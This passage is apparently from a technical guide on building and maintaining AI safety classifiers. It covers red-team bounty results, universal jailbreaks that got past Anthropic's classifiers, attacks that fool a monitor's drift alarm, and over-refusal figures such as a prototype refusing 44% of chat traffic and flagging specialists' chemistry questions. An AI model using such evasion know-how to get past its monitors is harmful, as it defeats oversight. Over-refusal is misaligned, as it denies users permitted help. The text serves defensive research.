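When the researchers removed the examples generated from the harmless categories but kept the general pool of harmless requests, detection fell sharply at the same false positive rate. The general pool evidently wasn't enough to teach the classifier what it should and shouldn't flag. Removing any one of the three groups of harmless categories also made the classifiers worse. The harmless list included harmful requests on other subjects, such as phishing, because this classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons.

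Larger training sets and more kinds of rewriting improved detection, again at a fixed false positive rate. But poor examples could make a classifier worse, so the researchers left automatically generated attacks out of the later classifiers' training data. The supposedly harmless examples that came with those attacks were too close to the harmful categories.

### Refusals and red-team results

In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype. None found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so this wasn't evidence that a usable classifier would be as robust.

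An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.74% of traffic. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations and blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The improvements included more harmless categories, more training data, more kinds of rewriting, new thresholds and a different base model. The researchers made these changes together, so the fall from 44% to 1.74% doesn't measure the effect of data alone. The further fall to 0.38 points also reflects narrower rules.

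A low refusal rate on ordinary traffic can also hide a high one among specialists. The same classifiers flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU. The pharmacy company's classifier could likewise refuse questions from pharmacists, who have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous doses.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week. According to its February 2025 update, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four got past all eight questions, and one of them used what Anthropic considered a universal method, a single approach that worked on every question.

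Cunningham and colleagues followed this work with the system whose synthetic training data and silent production test appeared earlier. They compared four versions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
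| The same idea, with a cheap first stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Activation probe first, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The gains in this table came mainly from design. The researchers used the same basic recipe for synthetic data throughout, although they also moved to newer base models. Some attackers disguised answers to look harmless without the request, and a classifier that reads the request and answer together can recognise many of these answers. The large savings in compute came from screening all traffic with a lighter check and sending only the suspicious part to the larger classifier.

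Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from an earlier 0.38% to a final 0.05%. But when the researchers rebuilt the old design for this comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so about 93% of the drop came before the new design. Differences in rules, thresholds, training data or the traffic itself could all have contributed to that part of the drop.

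The evidence on robustness is also weaker than one might expect from the number of queries. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the oldest one, red-teamers would have a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Across the three newer systems, they found eight in 993,000 queries, when about 19 would be expected at the oldest system's rate. This is stronger evidence that reading requests and answers together helps, but the campaigns differed in their questions, rewards and underlying models. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using considerable effort and automated tools.

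The probe in the final system trained on about a quarter of the available synthetic examples, and adding more didn't improve it. A simple probe has fewer parameters to fit than a full language model, which might explain why it needed less data than the earlier classifiers. For future improvements, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using data that better represents production traffic and generating examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless.

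### Matching harmful examples with harmless ones

Developers can generate boundary examples in pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes open classifiers trained on about 1.26 million synthetic and transformed requests. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless requests with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) also pairs each risky example with a harmless one that shares its surface features.

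Pairing prevents the classifier from relying on particular words. Suppose the word "overdose" appears in 60% of harmful training messages and 0.1% of harmless ones. Its presence then multiplies the odds of harm by 600, and the classifier may flag a message from a parent whose child has swallowed tablets. If the company adds paired harmless messages until the word is equally common in harmful and harmless messages, the classifier has to use the rest of the message.

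The same reasoning applies to language. If every attack in the pharmacy company's training data were in English, the classifier might miss attacks in Polish. If Polish appeared only in attacks, the classifier might flag harmless messages from Polish customers. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore includes both harmful and harmless examples in each of its 46 languages.

Their smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored better on average across seven public tests than open classifiers with up to 27 billion parameters. It flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Because the other classifiers differed in many ways, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing. A 4.3% false positive rate would be far too high for a classifier that blocks users directly, though public tests contain more difficult cases than ordinary traffic does.

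Generated examples are useful only if they are varied and correctly labelled. *BARRED* (2026), which trains classifiers from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples, names diversity and faithfulness to the policy as the two main difficulties. Generated pairs can lack variety, as when a model repeats one story with different drug names, or be mislabelled, as when the "harmless" example in a pair breaks the rules. Paired data also makes suspicious words look less informative than they are, so a developer should mix it with ordinary traffic.

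### Learning from one to ten real positives

Some kinds of harm have almost no real examples. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (FAR.AI, 2025), Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether many negative examples can make up for a shortage of positive ones. The full paper, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compares probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives with probes trained on the same few positives and many negatives. They tested probes on the spam task, with 1,750 negatives, and on detecting dishonest answers, with 340.

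The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best kinds of probe. AUC is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. The other measure is the share of positives caught when the probe flags 1% of negatives.

| Task | Real positives | Change in AUC | Change in share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
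| Spam email | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on email | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on email | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

A simple probe looks for the difference between the average positive and the average negative. The earlier formula for the variance of an estimated gap therefore explains much of the pattern. If both classes have variance s², it gives

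s²/m₊ + s²/m₋,

where m₊ and m₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, it is 0.4s². Raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to about 0.2s², and a million more would hardly change it. Extra negatives can therefore remove at most half of this variance when the two classes start out equal in size, and after that only more positives help. With 100 of each, the variance is already just 0.02s², so there is much less to gain.

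Because the additional negatives were all emails, the probe may have learned to distinguish spam from ordinary email better than from other messages, which could explain the text-message results. A developer should therefore draw plenty of negatives from the traffic the probe will monitor.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the one to ten real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised the share of spam caught by 10.4 points for the five best kinds of probe, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Across all 13 kinds, tripling the number worked best. At 10 or 20 times the original number, results generally got worse, especially when there were very few real examples to start with. Some generated messages were very similar to one another, and the probes seem to have started learning the generator's style.

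Anthropic's classifiers benefited from far more synthetic data, probably because that data started from many categories and many ways of rewriting a request. A thousand generated variants of three attacks contain only three basic ideas, plus whatever the generator adds from its training. Language models' training data may cover a new kind of attack much less than it covers spam, so it is uncertain how much variants of a new attack would help.

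### Building the pharmacy company's dataset

For its classifier of attempts to obtain drugs illegally, the pharmacy company should first divide its real positives by person. If it has found 30 attempts by 20 people, it could train on those by ten people and test on the rest. It can generate one or two variants of each training example. For more examples, it should have pharmacists list the ways people try to obtain drugs illegally, then generate examples of each in several languages, in short and long messages, and in conversations where the purpose emerges gradually. Pharmacists should check a sample from each category, and the company should discard refusals and off-topic messages.

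Each harmful category also needs hard negatives, which are harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. Some can be generated as counterparts to harmful examples, but real questions from pharmacists, carers and patients are better where the company has them. After the first round of training, the company should add harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flagged. Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms in preliminary experiments by adding harmless categories that an earlier classifier had refused too often.

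A few thousand random messages from the trial can supply the ordinary negatives, including pasted medical records and conversations in Polish and Spanish. If the classifier does badly on long records, the company can try a design that examines short passages separately before paying to train on many more long inputs.

The data for setting the threshold must be separate from both the training data and the final test set. For a false positive limit of 0.1%, the company could score 100,000 new messages, set the threshold to flag the 100 highest, and read those 100. If one message in 1,000 is a real attempt, a perfect classifier's 100 flagged messages would all be real attempts, with no false alarms. The company should therefore leave real attempts out of the count and lower the threshold until false alarms reach the limit. It should also check the false positive rate on hard negatives separately.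 Sharma and colleagues similarly set separate limits for different kinds of harmless request and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

The threshold can be much lower if a flag only sends a message to a second check. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged fewer than one in 100 of those messages. Before the classifier blocks anyone, the company should run it silently on live traffic, because a threshold set on stand-in data may be stricter or looser than intended. The three earlier Anthropic systems had thresholds based on a 0.1% flag rate on public conversations, but they refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of real traffic.

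## How much old data to keep when attacks, rules and preferences change

Policy training changes the responses a reward model has to judge, but much of the change a developer faces comes from attackers inventing new methods, companies rewriting their rules, and people changing their minds about what makes a good answer. A developer who collects labels every week then has to decide what to do with the old ones.

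### How many weeks to use

If the change is slow and steady, the developer only has to choose how many weeks of labels to use. Suppose the developer wants to estimate an average that moves by d each week, always in the same direction, and collects k labels a week with noise variance s². This week's labels have no bias, last week's are off by d, and those from the week before are off by 2d. The average over the last r weeks is therefore off by d(r − 1)/2, and its expected squared error is

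s²/(rk) + (d(r − 1)/2)².

With s² = 1 and k = 100, the errors are as follows.

| Weeks used | d = 0.02 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0051 | 0.0075 |
| 3 | 0.0037 | 0.0133 |
| 4 | 0.0034 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.0036 | 0.0420 |

The best window is four weeks with the slower drift and two weeks with the faster. Setting the derivative to zero gives r²(r − 1) = 2s²/(kd²), so the best window also gets shorter as the developer collects more labels per week. With 1,000 labels a week instead of 100, the best window at d = 0.02 would be two weeks.

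The rule fails when the change is sudden. If the average jumps by 0.2 once every ten weeks, its mean rate of change is 0.02 a week, and the formula gives four weeks of data. But the developer would do better using only the weeks since the jump.

| Weeks since the jump | Error with a four-week window | Error with only the weeks since the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0050 |
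| 3 | 0.0050 | 0.0033 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |

The four-week window is too long just after the jump and too short later on.

Developers rarely know how fast the data is drifting or when it jumped. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, showed how to choose a window without knowing either. Their method starts with the newest example and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it compares the results from the latest r examples with those from the latest 2r. If they differ by more than four times a bound on the sampling error, the method stops and uses r examples. They proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee available to a developer who knows the drift. If nothing has changed, the method is almost as accurate as using all the data.

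With small samples, the constant factor can keep the method from detecting a small change. In the example, one week's average has a standard error of 0.1, so the method wouldn't stop at a one-week window unless the one-week and two-week averages differed by at least 0.4. A week after a jump of 0.2, they differ by only about 0.1. A developer can instead train a model on each of several windows and compare the models on separate recent labels, although 100 labels won't reliably reveal a jump that small either.

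*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) adapts the approach to estimating the frequency of each of several categories, such as the types of request in a product's traffic. It estimates the sampling error from the data, which can give a tighter bound.

All these methods use only an example's age to decide whether it is out of date. That makes sense when estimating an average that drifts, but a request for help with a cyberattack is still harmful a year later.

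### New attacks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a detector becomes outdated. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real chatbot users. About 900 of the jailbreaks have their original dates and came mainly from forums and similar sites. The researchers generated the other 3,000 by simulating the use of 76 jailbreaks from a website where visitors voted on them. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes.

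They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on the first month of labelled data. Without further training, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week on all the data so far, using either correct labels or the model's own labels for the new messages. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period.

| Training | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.1% false positive rate |
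|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as correct ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector recognised nearly all of the next week's attacks, so its labels were almost always right. Piet and colleagues kept all old examples and didn't test whether keeping only recent ones would have worked as well.

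Self-labelling can also reinforce mistakes. Suppose a new kind of attack appears and the detector catches 10 of the first 100. The other 90 are added to the training data labelled as harmless. A retrained detector that learns these labels will give such attacks about a 10% chance of being harmful, and if its threshold is 50%, it will label all of the next 100 as harmless. If the detector had caught 90 of the first 100, retraining would have taught it to catch the rest.

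Several changes to the procedure made self-labelling much less useful.

| Change to the procedure | False positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week of initial labels instead of a month | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data | 1% | 98.0% | 97.8% | not tested |
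| Training only the final layer | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The detector's uncertain verdicts are the most likely to be wrong, so training on those alone concentrates its errors in the training data. Buying human labels for the uncertain cases corrects those errors instead.

Piet and colleagues also tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of attack missing from the dataset, both of which use software to search for text that defeats a model's safeguards. The detector caught only 9% of one kind and 12% of the other. A second method caught 40% and 59%, respectively. It replaces the harmful request in a suspected jailbreak with ten others in turn and checks whether a language model answers them. This method is slower and raises more false alarms, so the researchers suggest using it to find new attacks for analysts to examine.

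Self-labelling would be riskier than these results suggest if attacks were rarer. About one in six messages in the dataset was a jailbreak. If only one in 1,000 were, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would produce about as many false alarms as correct flags, so about half of its new "harmful" examples would be harmless. The pharmacy company should have people check flagged messages before training on them.

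### Updating on unfamiliar messages

A detector can also look for messages unlike those in its training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a 137-million-parameter classifier. It calculates how far a message's internal representation is from the average representation of safe examples and from that of unsafe ones, adjusting for how much examples normally vary. If the smaller distance exceeds that of 99% of the training examples, the classifier treats the message as unfamiliar.

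In a test with ten kinds of jailbreak, this caught 95.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of the messages it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary messages, so most of its flags would be wrong if attacks were rare. Its training also used 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, which probably made the test easier.

Yang and colleagues then updated the classifier on the attacks it had flagged, one at a time. The classifier typically needed two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new kind of attack, but the slowest kind took 38. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. With both methods, the classifier typically caught all the held-out attacks. On ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, its F1 score was 85% with LoRA and 80% with full fine-tuning.

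An F1 score of 80% on the 954 ordinary prompts is no better than a classifier would get by flagging every prompt, because 640 of them were unsafe. All the update examples were attacks, so full fine-tuning may have taught the classifier to flag nearly everything. LoRA did better, but the published scores don't include its false positive rate. A developer can reduce this risk by mixing old harmless messages into every update and checking the false positive rate afterwards.

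### Alarms and recalibration

Labels usually arrive late, so a developer may want an alarm for distribution shift that works without them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested one that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample of earlier ones. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. If 95% of earlier scores were below 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.35.

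Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change. In 86.8% of them, the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a comparison stream without one. With the shorter window, the alarm went off after about 40 messages on average. But the streams switched abruptly from harmless messages to mostly harmful ones, and real changes are rarely so obvious. In a simulation where only some messages changed, the alarm went off reliably only once about 20% of traffic had changed. It would not detect attacks that make up one message in 1,000.

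The variety of ordinary traffic also matters. The false alarm rate of one classifier's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless requests that included creative writing and code. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using representative traffic.

The alarm measures changes in scores, so it can miss a loss of accuracy. An attack that fools the classifier gets a score similar to a harmless message's. With a small set of attacks designed to fool one classifier, that classifier's monitor failed to detect the change in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing scores with another classifier worked better. Of 49 attack prompts that one classifier scored as safe, 37 could be identified by a large disagreement with a second classifier, and 46 by a large disagreement with a third.

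Leong also tried using conformal prediction to correct the classifiers after an alarm without new labels. This method gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and uses labelled calibration examples to make the set contain the right label about 90% of the time. After an alarm, Leong gave more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new messages. The table shows how often the set contained the right label.

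| Classifier | Before the change | Reworded harmful requests | Same, after reweighting | Public jailbreaks | Same, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% | 69.0% | 76.5% |

Reweighting recovered little for three of the four classifiers because it gave every calibration example the same minimum weight. The weights came from a model that distinguished old messages from new ones using hundreds or thousands of numbers per message but only a few hundred messages, and for those three classifiers it separated the two groups perfectly. The equal weights kept the effective sample size at the full 300, which would normally be a good sign. Compressing each message's representation to 32 numbers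 raised the figures for public jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma, but Leong didn't test this on reworded requests.

A more fundamental problem was that the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so no weighting of the calibration examples could show how the classifier treats harmful ones. An alarm can justify buying new labels but can't substitute for them.

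### Rewritten rules

When a company rewrites a rule, its old messages still show what users ask, but some of their labels are now wrong. Suppose the pharmacy company has 10,000 labelled messages, 400 of which are questions about dangerous doses. Its old rule flagged all 400, and its new rule allows those from carers who want to prevent an overdose. If the company keeps the old labels and adds 100 new ones, 80% of its labels on this topic will still follow the old rule. If it discards the 400 messages, it loses many of its examples near the new boundary. Relabelling the 400 messages avoids both problems and takes 4% of the work of relabelling all 10,000.

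The company can find most of the affected messages by having a language model judge each one under both versions of the rule. Pharmacists would then label the messages whose verdicts differ, plus a random sample of the rest. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a similar audit, which checked samples from several public benchmarks against one set of rules and changed labels that contradicted those rules. The audit was expected to change few labels in a benchmark made up of clear requests for help with wrongdoing, so a developer can concentrate on borderline cases.

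The alternative is a classifier that reads the written rules each time it runs, so it doesn't need retraining when they change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. OpenAI recommends this approach when harms are changing quickly or a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier. The company launches some products with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns about the risks.

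OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested whether the models could apply several policies to the same text and get every verdict right. The larger model did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal policy reader. Because this measure requires every verdict to be right, it is strict. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each policy.

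Policy readers can be less accurate than well-trained classifiers and take a lot of computing power to run. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to choose which messages its internal policy reader checks. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power in some launches. Newer designs may need less. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports 93.7% accuracy at an average of 58 milliseconds per check, or 240 milliseconds if it also has to find the relevant rules.

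A model that reads a written policy may also fail to follow a change in the rules. *LPG* (2026) took unsafe examples and deleted the rules they broke, so that the right verdict became "safe". A general model with 4 billion parameters changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built to read policies, did so in only 36%. Perhaps its training taught it to recognise typical violations regardless of the rules.

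*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that four AI judges responded strongly to stricter or more lenient rules, but also changed some verdicts when the rules were reworded without a change in meaning. The judge least affected by rewording under one policy was the most affected under another, so a developer has to test its own wording. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a suitable test for image classifiers. The classifier judges the same image under two policies that require opposite answers, and passes only if it gets both right.

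Training can help models adapt when rules change. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) used contradictory examples to teach a 9-billion-parameter model to interpret policies instead of memorising one. The model matched or beat much larger models across seven areas of harm. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples in which a change to the rules or to an AI agent's behaviour changes the verdict. That model was 89% accurate on one benchmark but only 72% on another.

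A label that followed last year's rules is still correct, and can be useful for training, if the training example includes those rules. Developers should therefore record which version of the rules each label followed.

The pharmacy company could use a policy reader from the day a rule changes, while pharmacists relabel the affected messages. Once the rule is stable, the company could train a cheaper classifier on the corrected labels. If the company expects to change the rule again within weeks, that classifier may never be worth training.

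### Changing preferences

A change in preferences is harder to spot because nobody announces it and because people give inconsistent answers even when their views haven't changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked participants for moral judgements over several sessions and trained models on their earlier answers. For some participants, the models' predictions got worse over time in three of the four settings tested.

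Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a form of direct preference optimisation that gives less weight to older comparisons. The loss for a comparison from time step t is

−γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response),

where T is the current time step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The scores are the ones that ordinary direct preference optimisation uses, and γ = 1 gives the ordinary method. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps. If each of 100 past steps has the same number of comparisons, the effective sample size is about 39 steps' worth.

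The method's theory recommends

γ = 1 − √(B / (pT)),

where B is a limit on how far the preferences have moved in total and p is the number of parameters in a simplified policy. More change calls for a smaller γ and faster forgetting, but the developer has to know B. The same theory gives a limit on the policy's loss of reward that falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, if B stays fixed. Halving that limit therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times in standard results for preferences that don't change.

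Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with simulated preference changes. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the older comparisons and another labelled the newer ones and the test set. When the switch came late and reversed most preferences, the method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training.

The weights explain the size of the difference. If the switch happens at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the comparisons follow the new preferences, but with γ = 0.95 they carry about 65% of the weight. If the two reward models disagree on every comparison, discounting therefore moves most of the weight from reversed labels to correct ones.

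The method also helped when preferences changed gradually. In an experiment that moved from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, the method was more than 60% accurate, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference. When preferences didn't change, discounting did no harm. In a small synthetic test, using only recent comparisons eventually worked about as well but took more training steps.

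These experiments used known, artificial changes, and some set γ using the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. They also trained policies directly. The same weights can be used in a reward model's loss, but Son and colleagues didn't test how well a policy would perform if trained with a separate reward model.

A fixed discount also assumes that preferences keep changing. *PEARL* (2026) argues that they usually change quickly for a while and then settle. In that case, the developer should stop discounting comparisons made after preferences settled. Discounting by age treats all judgements of the same age alike, even if only some are out of date. If pharmacists now prefer shorter answers but still agree about drug interactions, old comparisons that depend on drug interactions should keep their full weight.

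### Choosing what to do with old data

The most useful test is to have current annotators relabel a random sample of old cases without seeing the old labels. The pharmacy company could take 200 cases from each important category. It should also ask annotators to repeat some recent cases after a week, to measure how often they disagree with themselves. If pharmacists reverse 12% of their judgements after a week and 14% after a year, their preferences have probably changed little, but if they reverse 30% after a year, their preferences have probably changed.

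The company should also measure the model's error on new cases, separately for harmful and harmless messages. It can then use the two results together to decide how to treat the old data.

| Finding | Likely change | Treatment of old data |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels still hold, but the model makes more errors on new cases | New attacks or topics | Keep it and add new examples |
| Old labels hold and both error rates are steady, but more or fewer flags are correct | The share of harmful messages | Keep it, correct the probabilities and reset the threshold |
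| Labels change mainly on cases covered by one rule | A new rule, or a new reading of it | Keep the messages and relabel the affected ones |
| Labels change more often the older they are | Gradual change in preferences | Give old labels less weight and relabel a sample |
| Labels change abruptly after a certain date | Sudden change in preferences or annotators | Relabel older cases if affordable, otherwise discard their labels |

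Old data can substitute for only a limited amount of new data, and that limit helps in choosing whether to reweight the old data or discard it. Suppose the cautious answer wins 52% of old comparisons and 60% of new ones. For estimating the new rate, any number of old comparisons is worth at most (0.60 × 0.40)/(0.60 − 0.52)², or about 38 new ones. A company with 20 new comparisons should therefore keep the old ones at a low weight, while a company with 1,000 gains almost nothing from them.

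The company should run the updated model alongside the current one before switching. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that does this for changes to written rules. It saves a fixed copy of the rules in use, tests each proposed version separately, and examines the cases where the two give different results. If the new version fails, the old one stays in place. The company's test set should include both old and new attacks, because attackers can return to an old method once an update has left the classifier unable to detect it.
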